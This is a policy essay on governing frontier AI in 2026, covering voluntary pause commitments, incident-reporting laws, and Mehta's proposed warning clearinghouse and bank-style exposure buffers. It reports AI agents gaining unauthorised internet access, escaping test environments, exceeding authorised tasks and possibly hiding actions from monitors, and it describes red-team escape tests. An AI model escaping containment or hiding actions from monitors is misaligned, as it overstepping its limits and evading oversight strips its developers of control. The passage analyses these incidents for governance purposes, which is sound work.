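A developer can rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy included commitments to pause. Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced these commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

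OpenAI paused some of its work several times that year. In August it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

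The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and closed the routes to the internet that they found. The company announced the restart on 23 October.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A rule for pausing therefore also needs to specify who must be satisfied before work resumes.

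Anthropic's change of policy strengthens the case for binding triggers, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind less careful rivals, whereas a law could make them all stop at the same point. Experience with famine relief also suggests that staff with an agreed rule don't have to debate how to respond during an emergency.

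The case for discretion is that nobody can list every important warning sign in advance. One early sign in 2026 was a collection of notes that agents had left for one another. A threshold based on test scores would have missed it. Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. Mehta warns that companies may rush to reach a milestone before stricter rules apply, or conceal their progress.

One compromise is to pause by default and require people to justify continuing. This works best for single experiments, where a false alarm may delay work by only a few hours. Pausing all training is far more disruptive, so a company or regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence first.

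Some precautions can be taken without waiting for a warning. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) recommends reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread, even when nobody can estimate how likely that harm is. OpenAI's new offline environments for training and testing, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, are an example.

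### Who outside the company must be told?

Two laws already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and New York's follows in January:

| Law | Time allowed for a report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

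The EU deadlines come from Fortune (2026). According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

These duties are legally binding, but they leave out many incidents that could serve as warnings. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

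New York's shorter deadline might not have helped either. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither 2026 breach is known to have injured anyone. If companies report only incidents that hurt people, regulators won't learn about the near misses that could have helped prevent those incidents. New York's public records law also exempts the reports, so outside researchers may not be able to learn from them.

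New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a company determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If such a rule had covered the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the company emailed Australia. But the rule would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, and the report would have gone to officials in New York, who would then have needed to warn the Australian agency.

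New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Under those duties, developers must send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This may matter more than the incident reports, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only.

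The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures. Tam explains in *United States* that bills before Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is not legally enforceable. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press (2026).

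In September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Such a channel could help one government explain that a stray AI agent, not its armed forces, had caused a cyberattack. But the channel connects governments, so they would first have to learn of the incident from the company. In November, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California had proposed further safety standards and ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies. Australia is considering mandatory incident reports.

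### A clearinghouse for warnings

Mehta proposes a system for AI models that companies use internally, such as those behind the 2026 breaches. It would combine a clearinghouse that passes warnings to people who can act on them with safety buffers modelled on bank regulation.

Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would send reports to a government coordinator in a standard format. The coordinator would judge how serious each one was and forward it to specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a response plan ready and would be independent of the company that sent the report.

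A central coordinator could also notice when several companies have the same problem. This would have been useful in 2026, when agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped from test environments, according to Régis and colleagues. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a clearinghouse could have saved at most about 35 of the 88 days.

For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Neither has the authority to demand reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary trial. Mehta also acknowledges that a government could misuse the information to spy on companies or pressure them, and recommends legal limits on its use and making the system subject to periodic renewal by lawmakers.

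### Bank-style buffers for AI

A bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Under Mehta's scheme, a company with a riskier model would have to spend more on testing and accept tighter controls. The main measure of risk is

exposure = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far.

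Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives an exposure of 3.15 × 10^25. The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The coordinator uses these higher values, so companies that reveal less face stricter controls. In this case, the exposure rises to 6.4 × 10^25, above the top tier's boundary of 5 × 10^25.

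A second measure counts the hours experts spent testing the model, weighted by their independence and access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as only 588, below the required 1,000. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent falls short on that too. The company would have to isolate the agent further, stop expanding its use and submit it to independent evaluation.

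Mehta describes the weights and boundaries as illustrative, and small changes to them could reverse the result. Each hour of testing by the company's own staff counts as 0.3 of an hour. If the weight were 0.65, the total would rise to 1,008 and the agent would pass without any further testing. Nobody has yet shown which weight best predicts actual harm.

Multiplying the three factors can also make a dangerous model look safe. With a reach of 0.01, the example agent would have an exposure of 2.1 × 10^24, about 4 per cent of the top-tier boundary. OpenAI's internal model might have scored similarly low on 7 July, because only a few staff used it and the test environment was supposed to contain it. Its agents were on the internet the next day. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but does not say what it should be. The coordinator would also recalculate exposure whenever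 a model's reach changed, but OpenAI itself took 11 days to raise the alarm after its agents got out.

Two kinds of trigger would tighten controls. The first is a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how quickly total exposure at the leading companies is growing over weeks to a few quarters. Regulators would use it as a guide, like the credit-to-GDP gap for banks. It wouldn't bind them, but they would have to explain their decisions publicly. The second is a test result above a level announced in advance, which could tighten controls immediately.

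The index could miss the industry-wide build-up of risk it is meant to detect, a weakness Mehta does not address. Autonomy and reach are relative scores, so they would stay the same if every model became twice as autonomous. If only the leading model did, the other models' scores would fall, although those models would be no safer than before. The index's other inputs, such as trends in benchmark scores, might still reveal the build-up, but measuring autonomy and reach on fixed scales would avoid the problem.

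Mehta recognises that the ratios and tiers could create false confidence. AI capability has no equivalent of a bank's auditable balance sheet, and no central bank could rescue the system if the buffers failed. The proposal therefore includes simulated emergencies to measure how long reports take to reach the right people and whether those people act on them. These exercises could test the clearinghouse before anyone agrees on the buffer weights.
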